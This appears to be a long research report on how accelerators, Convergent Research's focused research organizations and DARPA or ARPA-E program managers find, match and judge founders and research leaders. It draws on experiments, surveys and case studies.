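A team's performance can also depend on the teams working near it. Hasan and Koning (2019), in *Prior ties and the limits of peer effects on startup team performance*, tested this in an experiment at an Indian startup bootcamp. When a team's members had no earlier ties to others at the bootcamp, working near teams that performed one standard deviation better raised the quality of their prototype by two-thirds of a standard deviation. Teams whose members already knew many people there spent less time with their neighbors, and the neighbors'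 performance did not affect them.

The study gives a program a reason to fill a cohort with people who don't know one another, since they are more likely to learn from the people near them. That makes admissions more important, because the same result implies that a team surrounded by weak teams will do worse. The study doesn't show that strangers make better cofounders, because it measured ties to the rest of the bootcamp, not ties between cofounders.

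People don't necessarily seek out the most useful contacts when a program leaves them to mingle. Koning (2016), in *Field experiments in networks, innovation and entrepreneurship*, found that teams at a three-week bootcamp got better ratings from their peers when their contacts had more ideas to offer. But participants showed little sign of looking for such contacts, and mostly asked for feedback from past collaborators and people with similar backgrounds.

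### Friends, colleagues and strangers

Outside a program, founders often choose friends as cofounders. Noam Wasserman, who wrote *The Founder's Dilemmas*, found that each friendship within a founding team raised the founders' departure rate by 28.6%, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why friends shouldn't go into business together* (2015). For example, one friendship would raise a departure rate of 10% a year to about 13%.

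In the Kauffman Foundation's *Founder's Dilemmas*, Wasserman says teams of former coworkers are the most stable. Teams of friends and family are less stable than even teams of acquaintances or relative strangers. He thinks friends assume they trust each other and will agree, and so never check. People who know they are strangers raise awkward subjects earlier.

That is encouraging for anyone who matches strangers. If Wasserman is right, strangers mainly lack a history of working together, and a trial partnership is meant to give them one. Wasserman similarly advises people to "try before you buy" by doing a self-contained task together, as quoted in Goodreads' *The Founder's Dilemmas Quotes*. But his ranking can't show whether eight weeks in a cohort can adequately replace years at the same company.

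It also compares teams that people chose to form. Strangers who found a company together may have examined each other unusually carefully or had an especially good idea, while friends may be readier to start something on a whim. Stability is also an imperfect measure of success, because some founders leave when the company has outgrown them and some bad partnerships last for years. The World Economic Forum article mentions other research in which high-tech startups grew faster when their founders had worked together before. Growth is a better measure, but people presumably go back to the colleagues they found most capable, which could explain the result without any benefit from familiarity.

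Work connections also seem useful when a startup hires its first employees. Vera Rocha and Rhett Brymer found that ventures performed better if they hired people the founders knew from work, but hiring former schoolmates weakened the benefit, according to the Strategic Management Society's *When and when not to hire personal connections for your startup*.

Friends can still help a founder without becoming cofounders. In *Friendship at Work*, Field, Jayachandran and colleagues (2015) offered two days of business counseling to randomly chosen customers of India's largest women's bank, and invited some of them to bring a friend. The counseling increased business activity only among women who came with a friend. Four months later, these women also reported higher household incomes. The effects were stronger for women from groups whose customs restricted women's movements, so the friend may have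 mattered mainly as support, and a founder in London might gain less from bringing one.

Matched cofounders still need to discuss what happens when things go wrong. The guide in the Kauffman Foundation's *Founder's Dilemmas* (2016) suggests that they settle who does what and who decides if they can't agree, and that they discuss what they'll do if one of them drops out or can't keep up as the company grows. Two people can work well together for 48 hours without discussing any of this, so a program has to raise it.

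### Founding alone

Clifford and Bentinck expect every participant to find a cofounder, and many investors and accelerators are wary of people without one. In *Sole Survivors*, Greenberg and Mollick (2020) questioned this preference for cofounders. They surveyed people who had raised money on Kickstarter and studied 3,526 ventures that had become formal organizations. About 28% had one founder, 31% had two and the rest had more.

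The odds that a solo founder still had a for-profit business were 2.6 times those of a team of three or more, after allowing for differences such as industry, experience and the amount raised. If half of the larger teams were still in business, for example, about 72% of comparable solo founders would be. Solo founders also earned more than pairs and about as much as larger teams. Greenberg and Mollick suggest that some people have enough skills to manage alone, and avoid the harm that disagreements can cause.

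The study can't show what would have happened if the solo founders had taken on partners. As Greenberg and Mollick acknowledge, people choose whether to found alone, and those who do may differ in ways the survey didn't measure. Everyone in the sample had already raised money. Only 12% of the people they contacted completed the survey, and those whose ventures had collapsed may have been less willing to answer. A solo founder can also keep a small business alive for years without persuading anyone else to stay. Many of these ventures were in the arts, and the results may not apply to a company that needs several kinds of specialist from the start.

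Solo founders did have 42% lower odds of running an ongoing nonprofit or artistic project, but this doesn't mean that their nonprofits failed more often. The survey put each venture into a single category, such as an ongoing business, an ongoing nonprofit or a closed venture. Solo founders were much more likely to be running businesses, which left fewer running nonprofits.

*Going Alone or Together?*, a comparison of 70 new ventures, starts from the view that ventures with cofounders generally do better, but finds that successful solo founders succeed with help from "cocreators", people who contribute without becoming cofounders. A program that sends people home for not finding a partner could therefore lose some who needed only employees and advisers.

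### Do the trials make people better founders?

Someone who has been through two failed partnerships may choose the third partner more wisely, or give up on founding before wasting years on it. Castillo and Gibson both describe learning from their time in Clifford and Bentinck's program, but neither can know what they would have learned at an ordinary startup. Bentinck says that participants who don't build a company often join one founded by alumni as early employees. This suggests that employers value them, but the program had already selected them for ability.

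Becker, Ebbers and Engel (2023) followed participants through a five-month accelerator and found that people who were in contact tended to have similar levels of passion for founding. They attribute 57% of this similarity to passion spreading from one person to another and 34% to people seeking out others like themselves. Passion spread most readily within teams. Hacamo and Kleiner (2024), in *No Experience Necessary*, likewise found that peers who merely intend to start a company make others more likely to start one.

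This is evidence that a cohort can make people keener to found something. Being keener doesn't make them better at it, and could do harm if it leads someone unsuited to the work to quit a good job. Becker and colleagues found no such spread of passion for inventing, the kind of passion that is probably closer to what a research group needs.

Koning has better evidence of learning. At a separate three-day bootcamp for 167 startup founders, he found that those randomly paired with a better manager later developed strategies that involved more delegation and might pay off better. But these people had already founded companies and were getting advice from a peer, not trying out a cofounder.

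A direct test would keep some participants with their first partner and let others switch, then follow everyone for several years, including those who never formed a company. If the people who switched did better only in the company they founded then, the program probably improved the match. If they also did better in later jobs and in ventures with other partners, the trials probably taught them something. Boss and colleagues ran the team formation experiment closest to this test, but their main outcome is the quality of one pitch deck after 11 weeks.

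### Matching people to start a research group

Matchmaking also happens in academia. *Academic match-makers in sociology* (2026) examined papers by sociologists whom an intermediary had brought together. More than 40% appeared in journals in the top quarter of their field, compared with 31% of all papers. They also had more citations than papers from the same year by authors at a similar career stage, though they weren't much more likely to be among the most-cited 10%. Outsiders can evidently bring together scientists who do respectable work. The intermediaries may have spotted promising combinations, or may simply have known better researchers.

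The people starting a research group have to agree on more than company founders do. Company founders who disagree about what customers want can build something and see whether it sells. Researchers may disagree about which problem matters or what would count as solving it, and a new result may not settle the argument because each interprets it differently. A 48-hour trial can show whether two researchers enjoy working together and finish things, but it is too short to show how either reacts when an experiment they believed in has an ambiguous result.

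A better trial for researchers might be a small study lasting a month or two. Before starting, each could write down what they expect to find and which results would change their mind. Afterward they could compare how they interpreted the data. Splitting up would be harder after such a trial, because the pair would have to divide the data and possibly a paper. But if they fell out over what the results meant, they would do so before hiring ten people.

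Cofounders can also agree too much. Researchers who start a group usually choose both their colleagues and their question, the combination that left the German students overconfident. A program could introduce them to people outside their usual circle and have skeptical outsiders review their plans early. Assigning them random cofounders would be absurd, and giving them someone else's question would take away the freedom that helped the students most.

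Experiments on team composition offer some guidance on whom to introduce. Boudreau and Kaushik (2024), in *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams*, found that the best product development teams had two people from each of two fields, provided both fields were relevant to the problem. They think that divisions between subgroups mattered more in this setting than the team's range of knowledge. Boss and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hoogendoorn and others in which student teams with a moderate spread of cognitive ability did best, while a team's average ability made no difference to its results. Both studies concern business or product teams, so they are weak evidence about who should found a laboratory. They do suggest that a lone engineer among theorists, or a lone theorist among engineers, may contribute less than the team expects.

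A program also can't judge a research partnership by whether it lasts. *Team Stability* (2026) models how people form teams by mutual consent, and counts a team as stable if no member would rather leave or work alone, even if a newcomer has made an existing member worse off. People may stay together because their alternatives are poor. In a company, a lack of customers will eventually break up a comfortable but unproductive pair, but two researchers with a patient funder could continue for years.

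The pool of possible partners is different too. A startup program can recruit 50 people who have never met and whose skills suit many kinds of business. In a small research field, only a handful of people may want to work on a given question, and some of them will already have shared an office or written papers together. If Wasserman's ranking holds for researchers, those former colleagues are the most promising pairs, and a program could learn more about them by talking to people who have worked with them than by running another two-day trial.

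## Convergent Research: finding leaders for focused research organizations

Convergent Research, an American nonprofit, looks for people who already know what they want to build. It identifies tools and datasets that a field of science lacks, then needs someone to lead a team to build each one. Entrepreneurs First admits people who don't yet have an idea and watches them search for one. Convergent's founders tend to arrive with a technical plan but no money or staff, and often little experience running an organization.

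### The gap between a laboratory and a startup

Over the past two decades, the cost of reading a million letters of DNA has fallen from more than $5,000 to less than a penny. Biologists now use cheap sequencing for work that its developers never anticipated. Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025), in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, attribute cheap sequencing to a lucky mixture of the Human Genome Project, academic discovery and industry. They argue that science lacks many smaller capabilities like this and has no regular way to produce them.

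A university laboratory is a poor place to build such a tool. The work often takes many professional engineers on industry wages, and much of it can't be published, while academic careers depend on papers and grants. A startup can hire the engineers, but its investors will want it to sell the result rather than give it to the whole field. Government laboratories build large instruments but can be slow to take up new opportunities.

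Marblestone and Gamick, who cofounded Convergent, designed the FRO for projects that fall between these institutions. For the first FROs, they looked for projects that 10 to 30 full-time staff could finish in three to seven years for $20 million to $50 million. A team of 20 that spends $35 million over five years has $350,000 per person per year for salaries, equipment and everything else. Each FRO has its own chief executive.

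The product has to be a public good that other researchers can use. E11 Bio, for example, is developing an imaging system that it hopes will make maps of the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper.

### From brain mapping to a nonprofit

The idea for focused research organizations came from Adam Marblestone, Sam Rodriques and Andrew Payne, who were trying to map brains and knew one another through the neuroscientist Ed Boyden's group at MIT. Marblestone told MIT that their attempts to start large brain-mapping projects convinced them that medium-sized engineering teams lacked support. Rodriques described the idea in the last chapter of his 2019 PhD thesis.

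In 2020, Marblestone and Rodriques published a policy memo on FROs with the Federation of American Scientists, where both were fellows. Federal support was limited for the next five years, so philanthropists paid for the first attempts. Marblestone and Gamick founded Convergent in 2021. E11 Bio, one of the first FROs, launched in 2022 and took up the brain-mapping problem.

Rodriques, who has since cofounded a different kind of independent laboratory, treats the memo's details as guidelines. The memo suggested five years of funding up front, but he told FAS that a mission that needs three or seven years should get that long. He also considers the model an early-stage experiment.

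### How a project finds a leader

Convergent begins by interviewing scientists, holding workshops and paying for white papers to map what a field lacks. Marblestone and colleagues borrow the "tech tree" from strategy games, in which simple capabilities near the trunk make many later inventions possible. They look for gaps close to the trunk, and think there are perhaps 100 to 200 problems that suit an FRO. An earlier estimate of about 100, in Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025), came from multiplying 20 important fields by a few bottlenecks each, so these numbers are educated guesses.

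Scientists rarely write such ideas down unprompted. They have experiments to run and papers to finish, and sketching a $30 million organization makes little sense without a potential funder. Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu, who write about how science works, call these unrecorded ideas "intellectual dark matter". Convergent tries to collect these ideas through fellowships, competitions and open calls, and talks to funders at the same time so that scientists have a reason to take part.

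Convergent then turns down anything that another institution could do. Its *Get involved* describes four common near misses: a scientist who wants more money for their laboratory's existing work, a startup that would prefer donations to investment, a plan to put 20 excellent researchers in a building and let them follow their own interests, and a direct attack on the biggest problem in a field. Convergent has also ruled out three or four ideas because they might do too much harm.

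The third and fourth exclusions limit the model to a small part of research. Even a very talented scientist with an original agenda would fail this screen without a particular product in mind.

The person who proposes an idea usually expects to lead it, so Convergent judges the idea and the person together. It reads a proposal of a few pages, consults experts and talks to the proposers. Its requirements for the person are fairly loose. In its *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK*, Convergent asks for technical expertise, entrepreneurial spirit and commitment to the public good, but not for experience of starting anything. It accepts solo applicants but urges them to find a cofounder, because teams with both technical and operational skills have done best.

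The proposal probably filters out more candidates than these criteria do. Only someone who knows a field very well can explain which instrument it lacks and how to build it, but that explanation is much weaker evidence that the person can manage 20 employees.

Convergent doesn't fund FROs itself, so the next step is to find donors. It helps a team develop its idea only if a donor in its network might be interested, so a capable founder with a good idea can still fail to start an FRO because no donor cares about the field. The team then writes a long technical proposal with milestones, which outside experts review. A donor can anchor a new FRO with $10 million or more, and others can join with $1 million or more, sometimes on condition that the work goes well. A donor can also pay prospective founders to reduce the project's risks while they write the proposal.

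Once an FRO is running, Convergent acts as what it calls "mission control", dealing with funders, helping with technology transfer and sitting on the board. Gamick is on the boards of at least five FROs, according to Metascience's *Anastasia Gamick*. Marblestone and colleagues say Convergent can hold a team to its most important milestones and guide changes among its executives. They say it also helps teams argue for a change of direction, which puts it on both sides of some conversations with donors.

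Each FRO plans from the start for how it will end. Its work might pass to a permanent foundation, a government program or a company. A committee of outside experts helps find users and successors. Convergent tells potential recruits that if the project succeeds, they will be among the leading experts in whatever field or industry follows.

### The UK residency

At first Convergent trained founders case by case. In 2025 it tried its first cohort, with ARIA, the British funder that Clifford then chaired. ARIA had picked Convergent from almost 200 applicants as one of nine outside partners, and wanted FROs to advance its chosen research areas.

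Applicants could first submit a short concept paper for comments and use an online platform to look for teammates. Then they wrote a five-page proposal. Selected teams had an hour-long panel interview in April, and finalists spent a day in May presenting and working on their ideas in front of staff from both organizations.

Shah (2026) reports in *One year of Activation Partners* that over 90 proposals arrived. Five teams, or about one in 18, got places. ARIA's *Innovator Circles, FROs, and a look into biological computation* describes the teams' members as former startup founders, leaders of research institutes, faculty and other scientists. Two teams worked on environmental data and ecological monitoring, one on heat-resistant algae for coral reefs, one on brain connectivity and one on hardware for governing AI.

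The residency ran from June to December. Participants could each receive £20,000 and keep their jobs, but had to set aside 20 hours a week. They spent four or five of those hours in online workshops and training, and most of the rest on a technical and operational plan. They also interviewed likely users and ran a workshop for people in their field. Marblestone hoped teams would pick up habits from one another, such as acting quickly and finding early adopters.

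At the end, they pitched to a panel of funders. ARIA chose two teams, which launched in April 2026. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) gives the details.

| Stage | Teams | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Over 90 | Feedback on concept papers |
| Residency | 5 | £20,000 per participant, training and mentors |
| Launch | 2 | £7 million for Echo Labs, £14 million for Meridial |

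Kaja Wasik, Tosca Tindall and Molly Blank founded Echo Labs to measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems by combining large-scale field measurements with machine learning. Mehmet Fisek founded Meridial, which is building a microscope system to follow the connections between brain cells in living animals over time. Researchers now map these connections mostly from static snapshots. Fisek's team hopes that drug developers will use its system to see how a treatment changes the brain.

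Two teams out of five is a high success rate, but ARIA had said in advance that it expected to fund one or two, so the rate reflects its budget as well as the quality of the teams. Echo Labs also received less than the £10 million to £14 million that ARIA had told applicants to plan for in its call. Shah calls the awards "anchor funding", which may mean that other donors are being sought.

The residency informed ARIA's decision to commit £21 million. With two or three paid members per team, the stipends came to £200,000 to £300,000, or a little over 1% of that sum. Staff and events added to the cost, but it would be worth spending even several times the stipend total to avoid one bad award.

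It is harder to say how much the funders learned. Six months is long enough to see whether cofounders get on, respond to criticism and talk to users. But the teams worked part time and mostly on plans, so the funders learned little about how they would handle a failed experiment or an employee who wasn't working out. Most residents were also experienced and might have started something anyway. The other three teams' progress without the award would be some of the best evidence on this question, but ARIA's launch announcement doesn't mention them.

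### What Convergent says it learned about founders

Marblestone and colleagues published their lessons in the fall of 2025, after four years and nine launches. They describe their own organization but are specific about what went wrong.

They had worried about recruitment because an FRO can't offer a professor's freedom and job security or a startup's valuable shares, and it will probably close within a few years. People came anyway, including heads of academic departments and founders of corporate research laboratories, and Nobel laureates asked whether the model might suit their projects. FROs still find it hard to compete with large technology companies for some of the best-paid positions. These examples show that the model can attract distinguished people, but not how many good candidates turned it down or whether distinguished scientists make good chief executives.

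Setting milestones was harder than Convergent Research expected. Many early proposals copied DARPA, the US defense research agency, which writes numerical targets into its contracts. These targets were too rigid, because nobody could tell years ahead which ones would still make sense. Startup measures such as revenue or the next funding round didn't fit either.

Convergent now advises teams to have one fixed long-term goal and to revise their near-term goals several times a year. Quarterly objectives can be as ordinary as onboarding a laboratory manager. Convergent also recommends a few points at which the team checks whether the project's premise still holds and stops if it doesn't.

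This is sensible advice for a team, but it makes progress harder for a funder to judge, because a team that revises its targets every few months can always be roughly on schedule. The stopping points should solve this problem, yet Marblestone and colleagues give no example of an FRO that reached one and closed. Perhaps all nine deserved to continue. If so, they did far better than the startups in Kerr and colleagues' study, more than half of which lost money for their investors.

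Founders had the most trouble with management. Some struggled to make important decisions quickly, to release something before it felt perfect, or to lead a growing and changing staff. Graduate school seldom teaches scientists these skills. Convergent now recommends an executive coach for each leader and wants operational and technical managers with industry experience to join early. It also provides some personnel services centrally and encourages leaders to advise one another.

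Another mistake Rodriques has seen founders make is assuming that several years of guaranteed money let them focus only on research. He wants them to publish early and keep talking to funders even when they don't need money, because both bring criticism that improves the work. He also warns against big egos, which he thinks are a particular danger for founders from academia.

This evidence doesn't show who will make a good leader. Convergent hasn't published a comparison of founders with and without coaches, and nine organizations would be too few for a reliable one. But its advice suggests where scientists most often need help. They are selected for their technical judgment, then spend much of their time hiring people and making decisions with too little information. A funder could provide a coach and an experienced operations manager for a small part of a $30 million budget.

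### Lean FRO: software with many users

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. Convergent noticed Lean early in its mapping work and had a hunch that better infrastructure for mathematics would help many other fields, even though mathematicians often need only pen and paper.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and Sebastian Ullrich founded Lean FRO to develop it further. The organization announced its founding in July 2023, with gifts from the Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin (Lean FRO, 2023). It had five years to make Lean easier to use, able to handle larger projects and eventually self-sustaining.

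AI then made Lean much more important. An AI system can produce a long, convincing proof that is wrong, and Lean can catch the error without a human reading the proof. Google DeepMind's systems used Lean in reaching a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a system from the startup Harmonic reached gold-medal level in 2025. Marblestone told FAS that new companies worth over $1 billion are emerging partly because of the FRO's tools.

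Lean FRO, now in its fourth year, has shortened its roadmap to six months, from September 2026 to February 2027, because it thinks the field is changing too quickly for a yearly plan. It has decided not to build a debugger, which users often request, because AI agents are already good at finding faults in code. It is making its software easier for those agents to use and runs three AI projects of its own. In one, mathematicians choose what to prove, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge the work before it enters a shared library.

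Marblestone and colleagues recommend this kind of flexibility, and funders can still judge progress here. Lean FRO intends to measure its new writing and teaching tools by how many people actively use them and by what those people publish. Active use is informative even when software is free, because users can abandon it.

Lean FRO's success is weaker evidence about finding leaders. De Moura had already built the product and attracted a community, so Convergent was backing an obvious candidate. Lean would probably have benefited from the AI boom under any management, though a full-time team could presumably keep up with demand better. The FRO still has to become self-sustaining before its five years end in 2028. Harmonic, whose system depends on Lean, is among Convergent's donors, so some companies that benefit from Lean may be willing to help fund it.

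### Forest Neurotech: a nonprofit with a startup inside

Forest Neurotech wants to use ultrasound to observe and change brain activity with less invasive surgery than other implants need. Sumner Norman, Tyson Aflalo and Will Biederman founded it to build on research at the California Institute of Technology. It developed inside Convergent before launching in October 2023, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, gave it $14 million, the Los Angeles Business Journal reported.

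Forest saved months of work by partnering early with Butterfly Network, which makes ultrasound devices on a chip, instead of designing all its own hardware. Marblestone and colleagues credit Forest with the first images of human brain activity made with such a chip.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it was joining the first funding round of Merge Labs, a new brain-computer interface startup. The round was worth about $250 million, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman*. WIRED's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs* reported that Merge is a spinoff from the nonprofit Forest, which will continue to operate, and that several Merge cofounders are also affiliated with Forest.

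On one reading, this is how an FRO should end. Schmidt's donation helped pay for work that investors might have considered too early, and the results then attracted about 18 times as much private money. It is also the clearest case of an FRO's work passing something like a market test, although so far only long-term investors, not patients, have judged it.

Forest may not have needed donations. Convergent's own rule is that a project should be a startup if it can be one without giving up much of its mission, and investors were already funding brain-computer interfaces. Synchron, another company in the field, has raised $345 million. The best argument for using donations is that a company would have kept its methods to itself. Forest has promised to share its tools and discoveries with other scientists, according to Business Wire, and Convergent says academics and nonprofits will always be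 able to use an FRO's inventions in research for free. Donors can judge what their money achieved by how much Forest publishes now that some of its founders also have a company to protect.

### Counting the FROs and their results

Convergent and its partners have given different totals for the organizations it has launched. The UK call mentions eight public FROs, ARIA counted nine in September 2025, and Marblestone told FAS there were ten a few months later. Some of the difference is growth. But when Convergent announced its partnership with ARIA, it also claimed ten launches, then listed seven that were running and three that it was still building.

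The number of FROs that had publicly started rose from seven to eight, then to nine by the fall of 2025. ARIA gave a figure of ten in the US by April 2026, and adding Echo Labs and Meridial makes 12. The total excludes Bind Research, a British FRO that is trying to develop drugs for proteins with no fixed shape, because it started outside Convergent. Its initial support came from a government program called the Research Ventures Catalyst.

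Convergent Research's *About us* gives the total raised as almost $400 million. That averages about $33 million for each of 12 FROs, in the middle of the original range, although some of the money must pay for Convergent's own staff and mapping work.

Marblestone and colleagues give at least one result for each of the nine FROs that had launched by late 2025.

| FRO | What it is building | A reported result |
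|---|---|---|
| Cultivarium | Ways to grow and engineer any microbe | Software that predicts growth recipes from genomes |
| [C]Worthy | Software for measuring carbon capture in the ocean | Models and atlases of several removal methods |
| Dragonfly | A telescope for mapping faint matter in the universe | First light on a prototype |
| E11 Bio | Cheaper maps of brain wiring | A new way to reconstruct neural circuits |
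| EvE Bio | An open map of how approved drugs act on human proteins | The largest public dataset of its kind |
| Forest Neurotech | Ultrasound devices for the brain | Human brain imaging with an ultrasound chip |
| IMPRINT | Methods for reading disease history from immune cells | A statistical model of how one type of immune cell develops |
| Lean FRO | Software for checking proofs | Use by leading mathematicians and AI companies |
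| PTI | Protein measurements in single cells at a hundredth of the cost | Over 27 times as many samples analyzed together |

This is substantial work for organizations a few years old. But Marblestone and colleagues say they want each FRO to point toward a new way of working for a whole field, and only Lean's entry includes outside users. The other entries cover only what the FROs made. A new dataset may take years to change how people work, so the lack of named users isn't a sign of failure yet.

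The incubator is also the source of most of these claims, and they can become stronger as others repeat them. The Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) increased the number of samples it can analyze in parallel by a factor of about 27. In the interview with the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), this became a 27-fold improvement in "cost-performance". By July 2026, FAS's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* was describing a 27-fold reduction in the cost of proteomics, citing that interview. Running more samples at once should make each one cheaper, but sample preparation and data analysis also cost money, so the total cost per sample needn't fall by the same factor.

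### Cost, donors and government money

An FRO is an expensive bet to place on a first-time leader. FROs try to raise as much of their budget as possible at the start, because a fast-moving team can't easily stop to look for money halfway through. Donors therefore commit most of the funds before they learn much, so Kerr and colleagues' argument for cheap early tests applies with some force. Marblestone and colleagues want new forms of funding that would give a team just enough to face its first challenges and find out whether a full FRO makes sense.

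Some projects may not need so much philanthropy. FreakTakes' *The BBN Fund* proposes research groups modeled on the firm BBN, which would pursue an ambitious technical goal while supporting themselves with contracts and grants. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *UK Horizons*, Alex Obadia, a program director at ARIA, compares FROs to startups with venture capital and BBNs to startups that grow without it. Paying customers would also tell a BBN early whether its work was useful. But a BBN needs customers who want something it can make on the way to its goal, and their requests could easily pull it away from that goal.

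Donors strongly influence which FROs exist. Convergent names more than 40 funders, including foundations, companies and government agencies, so it doesn't rely on a single patron. But it doesn't say how much each gave, and an individual FRO may depend heavily on one donor. Rodriques describes the current process as somewhat ad hoc "match making" and thinks government agencies could run more predictable open competitions.

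The US government has started to do so through NSF's X-Labs initiative, which began in December 2025 as Tech Labs, with up to $1 billion in milestone-based funding, and had grown to $1.5 billion by May 2026. Adam Russell, who runs it, told Ruiz he had followed the discussion since the early days of FROs. The idea of a larger federal program also came partly from Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. He had proposed 25 laboratories that would each receive $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, AIP reported. At the upper end, one laboratory would cost $350 million, seven times as much as the largest FRO in Convergent's specification.

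X-Labs won't all resemble FROs. Rodriques hoped federal money would fund work far from any market, because private investors already support commercial technology. Yet NSF said in its original announcement that Tech Labs teams should produce commercially viable platforms ready for private investment.

Pierre Azoulay, who led the HHMI study, has argued in *Science* for skepticism about using government funding to expand independent laboratories. Other critics fear that X-Labs will take money from universities, or that such independent laboratories won't be accountable to the public. Daniel Correa, chief executive of the Federation of American Scientists, replies that the program takes up only about 2% of NSF's research budget and that the money comes from the directorate in charge of it, not from ordinary research grants. His organization published the original FRO memo, so he isn't a neutral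 judge. The program's small share of the budget limits the damage if the idea fails, but it isn't evidence about whether these laboratories will do better than grants would have.

Correa also argues that universities can benefit, and the first selections support this. In December 2026 NSF announced plans to fund seven teams working on scientific instruments. One team, at MIT, plans to build microscopes that read the molecular state of cells from light. Another is Theia Labs, a Convergent project to map proteins and sugars inside tissue one molecule at a time. The teams must make some technical progress during their nine-month trial phase, while the UK residents only had to produce a plan.

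## Brains and Big if True Science: training people to design research programs

An FRO is one team building one thing, so it doesn't suit a problem that nobody knows the best way to solve, or one that needs more kinds of expertise than a single organization has. A funder can instead pay several teams to work on different parts of the problem or to try rival solutions, but someone has to decide what the teams should do and which ones to back. DARPA calls this person a program manager, and ARPA-E, its counterpart for energy, calls them a program director.

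*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that DARPA had roughly 100 program managers in 2018 and spent about $3 billion a year on outside research. That is around $30 million a year per manager. Few scientists ever do such a job, and newer agencies such as Britain's ARIA have no pool of former managers to hire from. Two accelerators, Brains and Big if True Science, try to prepare people for the job.

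### From a goal to a handover

An ARPA-E program director usually joins from a university, a company or another part of government for three years, and can spend up to half of that time designing one program. The director talks to researchers and businesses, holds workshops and looks for an important but neglected goal. Colleagues then try to find fault with the idea. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that several former directors thought the worst outcome of a first pitch was for nobody to challenge it.

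A program can also start with an unusual researcher. In Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, Joshua Elliott, who managed DARPA programs for six years, gives the example of Douglas Engelbart. People in computing thought Engelbart was a lunatic, but DARPA backed him, and in 1968 he demonstrated something much like a video call.

The director next works out what stands in the way of the goal. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) describes BEEST, a program ARPA-E opened in 2010 to make electric cars more practical. One large obstacle was the battery, which typically cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour of storage. BEEST set a target of $250 or less per kilowatt-hour, with more than 200 watt-hours of storage per kilogram.

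There were several possible ways to reach that target, so BEEST divided $35 million among ten teams. Some worked on new electrode materials, while others worked on manufacturing methods or on batteries without lithium. Dividing the work this way also shifts risk from the teams to the program manager. DARPA managers build high-risk programs out of lower-risk projects, Benjamin Reinhardt argues in a 2020 essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why and how does DARPA work?* (2020). Each team has a job it can probably do, while the manager is responsible for the less certain idea that the results will add up to something important.

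The director then chooses the "performers", the agencies' term for the people who do the research. A former DARPA manager recalls in *The DARPA Model* that a call for proposals typically attracted five to ten times as many proposals as the agency could fund. Directors can also influence who works together. Robert Taylor gave the contract for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, to an assembled team that included the firm BBN rather than to the defense company Raytheon, because he thought the team was a better cultural fit.

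Once the work begins, performers report every quarter. The director can change their milestones, give them more time or money, or end a project. Finally, somebody has to use the result. ARPA-E has staff who help performers plan how to move their technology from the laboratory into use, though the National Academies concluded that the agency should rethink this part of its work.

These tasks require different skills from running a laboratory or founding a company. A laboratory head usually has an approach to defend, and a founder has to commit to one product and persuade others to do the same. A program director has to understand several approaches well enough to compare them, fund rivals at the same time, and sometimes cut the funding of a researcher more distinguished than the director. Researchers must also trust the director, who is also talking to their competitors, with unpublished ideas.

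The job is easier in other ways. The agency already has money and a system for awarding contracts, so the director doesn't need to build an organization. Directors also leave after a few years, often before their projects finish. Azoulay and colleagues consider this a risk, because a program's failure may not affect the director's next job.

### How well program directors choose

ARPA-E is a good place to study directors' judgment because it collects outside reviews of every proposal but lets directors overrule them. Goldstein and Kearney obtained the scores for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. Each proposal had three reviewers on average, who scored it from 1 to 5. Goldstein and Kearney worked out which proposals would have won if each program had funded the same number but chosen those with the highest average scores.

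Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% would not have been funded under that rule. Directors paid some attention to the scores, since ignoring them would have made the figure about 69%. But among proposals with the same average score, they tended to prefer those the reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. They were also more likely to fund proposals that reviewers called "creative".

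Goldstein and Kearney found no consistent difference in outcomes between the projects that reviewers' scores would have selected and the low-scoring ones they would have excluded. Overall, 45% of the finished projects led to a publication, 42% to a patent application and 32% to some sign of progress toward the market, such as private investment.

This is limited evidence that the directors chose well. With only 165 projects, the estimates are imprecise. For patent applications, the data are compatible with low-scoring projects doing anywhere from 20 percentage points worse than the rest to 25 points better. Nobody observed what happened to the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down, so the study can't show whether directors chose better than reviewers would have. And if review scores predict very little, a director could have picked low-scoring proposals at random and got much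 the same result. Still, letting one person decide gave ARPA-E a more adventurous set of projects without obviously worse short-term results.

Directors may know things about applicants that reviewers don't. *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation*, a preliminary draft by Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy (2025), examines DARPA's payments from 2012 to 2019. It defines a grantee as "connected" if the manager of its project had worked or studied there. For example, the software company Kitware became connected in 2018, when it received money for a project managed by Matt Turek, who had worked at Kitware for ten years.

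Connected grantees received $16 million to $20 million each on average, compared with $3 million to $5 million for the others. They also produced more patents and citations three years later, even after Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed for past patents and DARPA funding, so favoritism may not fully explain the larger grants. The same organizations showed no such advantage in programs whose managers had no connection to them. The researchers conclude that managers have useful inside knowledge, but managers may also work better with former colleagues once a project has started. Either way, capable applicants whom no manager knows may miss out.

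Directors rarely stop a project. Cheryl Martin, then ARPA-E's acting director, said in Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile* that the agency had stopped 18 of the 362 projects it had funded, or 5%, by around 2014. Some of the 362 were still running, so the final share may have been higher. Reinhardt puts DARPA's share at 10%.

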